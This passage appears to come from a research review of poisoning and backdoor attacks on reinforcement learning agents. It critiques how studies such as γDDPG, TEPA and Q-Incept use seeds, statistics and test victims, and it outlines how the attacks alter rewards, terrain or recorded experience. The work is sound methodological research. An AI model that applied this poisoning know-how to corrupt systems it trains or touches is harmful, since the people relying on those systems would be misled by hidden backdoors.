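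Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what a horizon based on uncertainty looks like. Their agent also uses a Wasserstein distance, but it measures the distance between the next state its model predicts and the one that really follows. A neural network learns how these errors add up over h moves from each state s. The agent then averages over plans of different lengths, with weights

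w(h | s) ∝ exp( −error(s, h) / τ )

where τ sets how strongly it avoids errors. In one test, the model was perfect in three rooms of a maze and completely wrong in the fourth. The agent looked far ahead in the three rooms and relied on the model much less in the fourth, and it did better than agents with a fixed horizon or no model. A short horizon also costs this agent less than a low discount factor would. After the last predicted move, it switches to an ordinary value estimate, so later rewards still count.

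To do something similar, a poisoning attacker would have to predict how the victim will behave after each change and track its own prediction errors. γDDPG doesn't predict the victim's behavior, so it has no such errors to learn from.

### Other reasons the attack may have worked

Changing the discount factor also changes which situations the attacker prefers. Suppose two changes to the terrain bring the same immediate reward, and the critic estimates the same later reward for both. One leads to a good situation with a discount factor of 0.80, and the other leads to a bad situation with a discount factor of 0.99. If the estimated later reward is 5, it counts as 4 after the first change and 4.95 after the second, so the attacker prefers the bad situation. If the reward is instead the negative distance from the target and the estimate is −5, it counts as −4 and −4.95, so the attacker prefers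 the good situation.

With negative rewards, the changing factor thus acts as a hidden penalty on effort and inaccuracy. This penalty could explain why WD changed the terrain so little, even if the factor has no effect on uncertainty. The attacker with a constant factor has no such penalty, and its reward covers only accuracy. It therefore has little reason to save effort, so its higher effort is expected.

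The two distance measures were also compared over different ranges. WD could lower the factor to 0.80, a horizon of 5 steps, while KLR could lower it only to 0.90, or 10 steps. Bector and colleagues gave KLR the narrower range because it performed best there. WD's advantage may therefore come from its wider range rather than from the Wasserstein distance. In an earlier short trial of 3,000 practice attacks, they had compared the two over equal ranges, and WD reached high accuracy more often in all five. This makes the range a less likely explanation, but the trial measured accuracy in training, and the constant factor of 0.90 had also done better than WD on that measure.

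The need to choose a range also weakens Bector and colleagues' objection that finding a good constant factor takes a search over many values, since the changing factor needed a search over ranges. Jiang and colleagues choose a constant factor by cross-validation. They set aside part of the data, plan with the rest, and keep the factor whose plans do best on the part set aside. In their experiments, this came close to the best constant factor for every amount of data. An attacker could do the same by setting aside some of its proxy victims. Bector and colleagues also say that a changing factor suits victims whose task or environment changes during training, but they did not test this.

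Two experiments could help separate these explanations. The first would test an attacker with a constant discount factor and an explicit penalty for effort. If it did as well as WD, the hidden penalty would be enough to explain the result. The second would test an attacker that uses the same discount factors as WD but in random order, to show whether it matters that the factor rises in bad situations.

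An experimenter could test the claim about uncertainty by varying what the attacker knows. If WD works by reducing the effect of not knowing the victim's internal values, its advantage over a constant factor should shrink when both attackers can read the victim's Q-table and grow when victims' learning rates vary more widely.

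## What random seeds reveal about an attack

What researchers learn from repeating an attack with new seeds depends on which part of the experiment the seeds change. In the γDDPG experiments, the WD attack beat the competing attacks on 20 test victims, but the experiments tested only one trained strategy per method. Testing the WD strategy on more victims would not have shown whether a second training run would produce an equally good one.

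### Attacker, victim and environment

| What changes | Examples | Claim the repetitions can support |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's training run | Initial weights of the attacker's network, noise in its practice | The method reliably produces a good strategy |
| The victim | Starting Q-table, random actions | A particular strategy works on victims it has not met |
| The environment | Terrain, task, target path | The attack works elsewhere |

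Chance events in a fixed environment, such as a slip on a slope, count as part of the victim's run because they vary between runs even on the same terrain.

A single seed can set all of these sources of randomness at once, so a paper that reports "five seeds" may have repeated the whole experiment five times, or trained one attack strategy and tested it on five victims.

Repeating an attack on the victim the attacker practised on shows that the result is reproducible, but only tests on new victims show how often the attack works on others. Suppose an attacker practises on a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and starting values of 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. The attacker finds that a reward of −1 for action 2 makes this learner switch to action 1 after 7 updates, and so always poisons 7 steps. The attack works on this victim every time, but if other victims' starting values for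 action 2 are spread evenly between 0 and 2, it works only on those that start below 1.09, or about 55% of them.

Which runs are most important to repeat depends on the purpose of the experiment. A real attacker can train several strategies and use the best, so a defender wants to know how well the best one works on new victims. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another needs to train several attackers with each method.

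### What the published experiments repeated

| Study | Attacker runs | Test victims | New to the attacker? | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, TEPA | No number given | No number given | Not stated | None in the text |
| *Poisoning the Well* | No number given | 20 groups per strategy | Half of them | Variation between groups |
| Bector and colleagues, γDDPG | 4 per discount setting | 20 per method | Half of them | Rank test on the 20 attacks |
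| Bector and colleagues, TEPA for comparison | 1 | 20 | Half of them | Same test |
| Rathbun and colleagues, Q-Incept | 5 per setting, one for each victim | 5 per setting | All | Standard deviation |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Attack recalculated for each environment | 100 environments per task and prediction | All | Percentage of successes |

The fifth row refers to *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025). Its attack, Q-Incept, plants a backdoor by altering a small share of the victim's recorded experience. It learns which actions to alter while the victim trains, so it needs no training beforehand. Each seed produces a new attacker and a new victim together. This makes every test fair, but when an attack does poorly, there is no way to tell whether the attacker trained badly or the victim was hard to poison.

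TEPA's reported accuracy of 95% must be an average of some kind, because the grid has only 16 cells and a single measurement can't fall between 15 out of 16 (94%) and 100%. Xu and colleagues do not say how many attacks the figure is based on.

Bector and colleagues write that each γDDPG practice attack targets "a randomly initialised victim" and that the victim always starts from "a single random pattern". These descriptions are compatible because the program filled the victim's Q-table with random numbers once and reused them at the start of every practice attack. The attacker therefore practised thousands of times on a victim with the same starting table, though the victim's later experience could differ.

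The four attacker runs used seeds 0, 7, 16 and 25, and the single TEPA run used seed 0. The seed used to train the attacker apparently also set the victim's starting table. If so, two runs could differ because of the attacker's network or the victim's starting table.

The paper tested the attack on ten victims with the training seed and ten with other seeds. It plots the two groups separately but pools them in its statistical test, which can hide a failure to generalise. For example, an accuracy of 1.0 on victims with the training seed and 0.6 on the others would average to 0.8. It is also unclear how much the ten victims with the training seed differed from one another. They would be identical if the seed fixed their exploration as well as their initial tables.

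*Poisoning the Well* uses the same half-and-half design for its Q-learners. For victims with neural networks, it also draws the initial weights of the unfamiliar half from a different range. This is a harder test than changing the seed, which gives new numbers from the same range.

The non-adaptive attack by Zhang's group follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't need repeated attacker runs. Their 1,000 runs in the five-cell corridor only had to average out random variation in the victim's learning. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, trained a message-sending attacker on millions of victims and then tested that one attacker on ten new ones. Their result is good evidence about that attacker, but little evidence about how often the training would succeed.

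### How much five successes prove

If each new victim has a probability p of resisting the attack, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n successes, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
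| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

An attack that has worked on all five victims tested may still fail on nearly half of all victims. Showing that it fails on fewer than one in 20 takes 59 tests without a failure.

Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept in seven environments at two poisoning rates each. In eight of these 14 settings, the trigger produced the planted action 100% of the time in all five victims, for a standard deviation of zero. A sixth victim could still behave differently. The researchers also averaged results over 100 episodes, which measures each trained victim more precisely but does not increase the number of victims.

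Most of their comparisons do not need more seeds because the differences are so large. On the Atari game Frogger, with 0.3% of steps poisoned, Q-Incept reached 100% and an earlier attack, TrojDRL, reached 4%. The results on Pacman at the lower rate of 0.1% are much less certain:

| Attack | Average success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Incept | 60.1% | 46.1 points |
| TrojDRL | 48.9% | 30.3 points |
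| SleeperNets | 42.7% | 41.4 points |

Q-Incept leads TrojDRL by 11 points here, but the standard error of that difference is about 25 points:

√(46.1²/5 + 30.3²/5) ≈ 25

A lead of this size could easily be luck. The average also describes the results poorly, because with a spread this large, the attack must have worked almost completely on some victims and hardly at all on others. For example, five victims with success rates of 100%, 100%, 80%, 15% and 5% would give nearly the same average and standard deviation as Q-Incept's.

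The same check helps interpret the paper's surprising observation that SleeperNets sometimes did worse with more poison. On Frogger, its success rate fell from 46% to 0% when the poisoning rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. The standard error is only about 4 points, so the drop is real. On Pacman, its success rate fell from 43% to 11%, but the standard error is 19 points, so the evidence for a drop is weak.

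Deep reinforcement learners vary a lot even when nobody attacks them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running animal, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the difference between the two learning curves was statistically significant. A difference caused only by seeds could therefore be mistaken for evidence of a better algorithm or, in an attack experiment, for a difference between two attacks.

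Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting intervals and the distribution of scores, not just averages. They also propose averaging only the middle half of the scores, which makes comparisons less sensitive to a few extreme runs. This average is better suited to comparing learning algorithms than to assessing risk. If an attack succeeds on one victim in five, the middle half may contain none of the successes, even though they still matter to the defender.

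### More victims or more attacker runs?

Suppose an experimenter trains m attackers and tests each on n fresh victims. Let σ_A be the standard deviation of true accuracy between attacker runs, and σ_V the standard deviation between victims of the same attacker. The standard error of the overall average is

√( σ_A² / m + σ_V² / (mn) )

More victims reduce only the second term. With σ_A at 0.2 and σ_V at 0.1, the results are:

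| Attacker runs | Fresh victims for each | Test attacks in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.046 |

With the same 100 test attacks, 20 attacker runs give an estimate more than twice as precise as four runs do. The 95% margin of error shrinks even more, from about ±0.32 with four runs to ±0.10 with 20, because four runs are too few to estimate the variation between runs well. An average accuracy of 0.7 from four runs would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 0.38 to 1.

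However, the extra attacker runs take a lot of compute. TEPA's training for the γDDPG comparison included about 20,000 practice attacks, so 100 test attacks would take about 0.5% as much compute as one more attacker run. This difference may explain why studies often have many test victims and few attacker runs.

If the claim is about one particular strategy, the variation between attacker runs no longer matters, and 25 fresh victims give a standard error of 0.1/√25 = 0.02.

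Bector and colleagues tested whether WD's lead was statistically significant with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size. WD won all 20 comparisons, for a p-value of about one in a million. That is simply the chance of 20 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin:

1 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

The p-value is the smallest the test can give with 20 pairs. Without the ten familiar victims, the probability of winning all ten remaining pairs by chance is 1/1,024, still well below the group's chosen threshold of 0.005. This is good evidence that WD's selected strategy does better on new victims in this grid.

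The test does not show that WD is the better training method, because all 20 attacks used the same pair of strategies. Comparing the methods would require treating each attacker run as one observation. Even if all four WD runs had beaten all four runs with a constant discount factor, a rank test would give a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, which is above the group's own threshold. With five runs of each, the p-value could be as low as 1/252, or 0.004. For the four WD runs against the single TEPA run, the lowest possible p-value is 1/5.

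### Picking the winner

When an experimenter tests many strategies and keeps the one with the best practice score, that score is likely to be too high, because luck probably helped the strategy come first.

Imagine 1,000 strategies that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 0.6 on new victims. Each gets one practice attack, and luck shifts its score with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 1,000 will then score about 0.92. How much of this advantage survives another test depends on where the luck came from. Suppose half the variance comes from how well a strategy happens to suit the practice victim's starting table, and half from that victim's random actions:

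| Test of the selected strategy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original score | 0.92 |
| Same starting table, new random actions | 0.76 |
| New victims | 0.60 |

Testing on the old seeds removes only part of the error. The experimenter selected the strategy because it really is better on that starting table, but this advantage does not help against other learners. In real training the error would usually be smaller, because successive strategies resemble each other and so there are fewer independent chances for one to score well by luck.

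γDDPG's selection had this problem. For each method, Bector and colleagues chose the strategy with the highest average accuracy in practice, and practice always began from one starting table. The ten test victims with new seeds correct for this choice, while the ten with the old seed do so only in part.

Their graphs of training progress have a similar bias because each point shows the highest score in a window of 75 practice attacks. If the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 75 will be about 0.24 above the average, compared with about 0.12 for a standard deviation of 0.05. The graphs therefore favor the more erratic method. The group's plots of how often each score occurred do not have this bias.

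Bector's group also picked the baseline's constant discount factor of 0.90 from five candidates partly because it did best in the tests. This gave the baseline an unfair advantage if the later comparison used the same test victims, but WD still beat it.

One way to avoid selection bias is to use separate seeds for each stage of a study. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) uses one set of seeds to generate maps for training, another for choosing the best version of the policy, and a third for the final results. Every method is tested on the same final maps, so none benefits from an easier set. The paper is about defending trained robots against false sensor readings, not about poisoning, but its protocol would suit a poisoning study.

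Ahmed trained the final version of the defence with three seeds, starting each run from the same earlier version, which came from a single training run. Under the most damaging attack, the robots succeeded 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the earlier version. The reported standard deviation of 6.0 points therefore measures only the variation from the last stage of training. A poisoning study that fine-tuned one trained attacker three times and reported three attacker runs would likewise leave out the variation from training the original attacker.

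### Fixed poison and retrained victims

Supervised learning allows a cleaner test of how an attack affects new victims, because the attacker can finish the poisoned training examples before the victim starts to learn. A researcher can then train many networks on the same examples, each from new initial weights, and count how many learn the error the attacker wanted.

Some attackers prepare for this test. *MetaPoison* (2020) optimises its examples against a group of networks at different stages of training, and restarts each network with new initial weights when its training ends. This makes the poison less likely to work only on one set of weights. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues design the examples using an already trained network, but test them on new networks trained from scratch.

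*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) shows why such tests matter. It compared published attacks under the same conditions and found that their success depended heavily on details of the test. Some of these attacks had been designed for victims that start from an already trained network, which are much easier targets than victims trained from scratch.

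Reinforcement learning has no exact equivalent, because the victim's actions determine what it experiences next. Two victims with different seeds visit different cells, so an attacker that watches them will poison each one differently, even though its strategy stays the same. The nearest equivalent is the attack by Lu and colleagues, which sends messages according to a fixed rule throughout the victim's training.

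An experimenter could still apply the supervised test to an attack on terrain by recording every change the attacker makes against one victim, then replaying those changes to new victims that the attacker doesn't observe. They would also run the normal attack on victims with the same seeds as the new ones. If the normal attack reached an accuracy of 0.9 and the replay 0.5, much of the attack's success would depend on observing the victim. If both reached 0.9, almost any Q-learner with similar settings would probably learn the target path on the final terrain.

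### One environment or many

Running more seeds in one environment does not show how an attack performs in another. The γDDPG experiment has 20 test victims, but its results all come from one 4 × 4 terrain with one target path.

Rathbun and colleagues found that TrojDRL succeeded 99.3% of the time on the game Breakout but 1.2% of the time on a motorway-merging task, even though it poisoned 0.1% of the steps in Breakout and 10% on the motorway. The standard deviation between seeds was below one percentage point in both. Someone who tested only Breakout would have seen nearly identical success rates across five seeds and had no warning that the attack would fail on the motorway task.

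The paper suggests some reasons. In Breakout, the target action is to do nothing, and doing nothing for a few moments rarely hurts the player. On the motorway, the target action is to merge right, which can cause a crash and end the episode. The motorway rewards are also always positive, so an attack that has to stay within the normal range of rewards can't punish the victim for ignoring the target action.

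Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested many more environments, but these are all versions of three control tasks with newly learned features. By the stricter of their two measures, attacks succeeded in all 100 vulnerable versions of the running-robot task and in 97 of the pendulum task. These results are compatible with failure rates of up to 3% and 8%, respectively, among versions made in the same way. They are strong evidence about these tasks, but a claim about control tasks in general would rest on only three examples.

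### What new seeds cannot test

A confidence limit applies only to victims like those in the sample. For example, if all starting values lie between 0 and 1, the attacker that always poisons 7 steps succeeds against every victim with a learning rate of 0.1, so it would pass a test with 59 seeds or 59,000. With a learning rate of 0.02, it succeeds only against victims that start below 0.15, or about 15% of them. Changing the seed doesn't change the learning rate, so testing more seeds at 0.1 can't reveal this weakness.

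Changing the random seed also doesn't change the victim's exploration strategy. Bector and colleagues point out that the victims in TEPA's original experiments mostly took the action with the highest estimated value from the start, while the softmax victims in their own experiments explored a lot early in training. This difference may partly explain TEPA's poor results in their comparison.

A different learning algorithm can matter more than a new seed. In the experiments of Telikani and Gandomi on restaurant data, the success rate of the same attack depended on which bandit algorithm the victim used:

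| Victim's algorithm | Attack success |
|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | 78.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | 76.6% |
| NeuralTS | 66.0% |
| RobustBandit | 58.2% |
| R-NeuralUCB | 53.4% |

The last two were designed to withstand corrupted data. NeuralTS was not, but it chooses partly at random, which Telikani and Gandomi think makes a single altered input less reliable. Repeating the attack on NeuralUCB with more seeds would have made the 78.8% estimate more precise, but it would not have shown that another learner would resist nearly half of the attacks.

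The effect of the victim's network also needs to be tested separately, because the network mattered more than the algorithm in the backdoor experiments by Liu and colleagues. To cover such differences, an experimenter has to choose several algorithms, settings and networks, keep some of them out of the attacker's practice, and run several seeds for each. Reporting results separately for each kind of learner would also show whether one kind resists the attack, even when most of the others are vulnerable.
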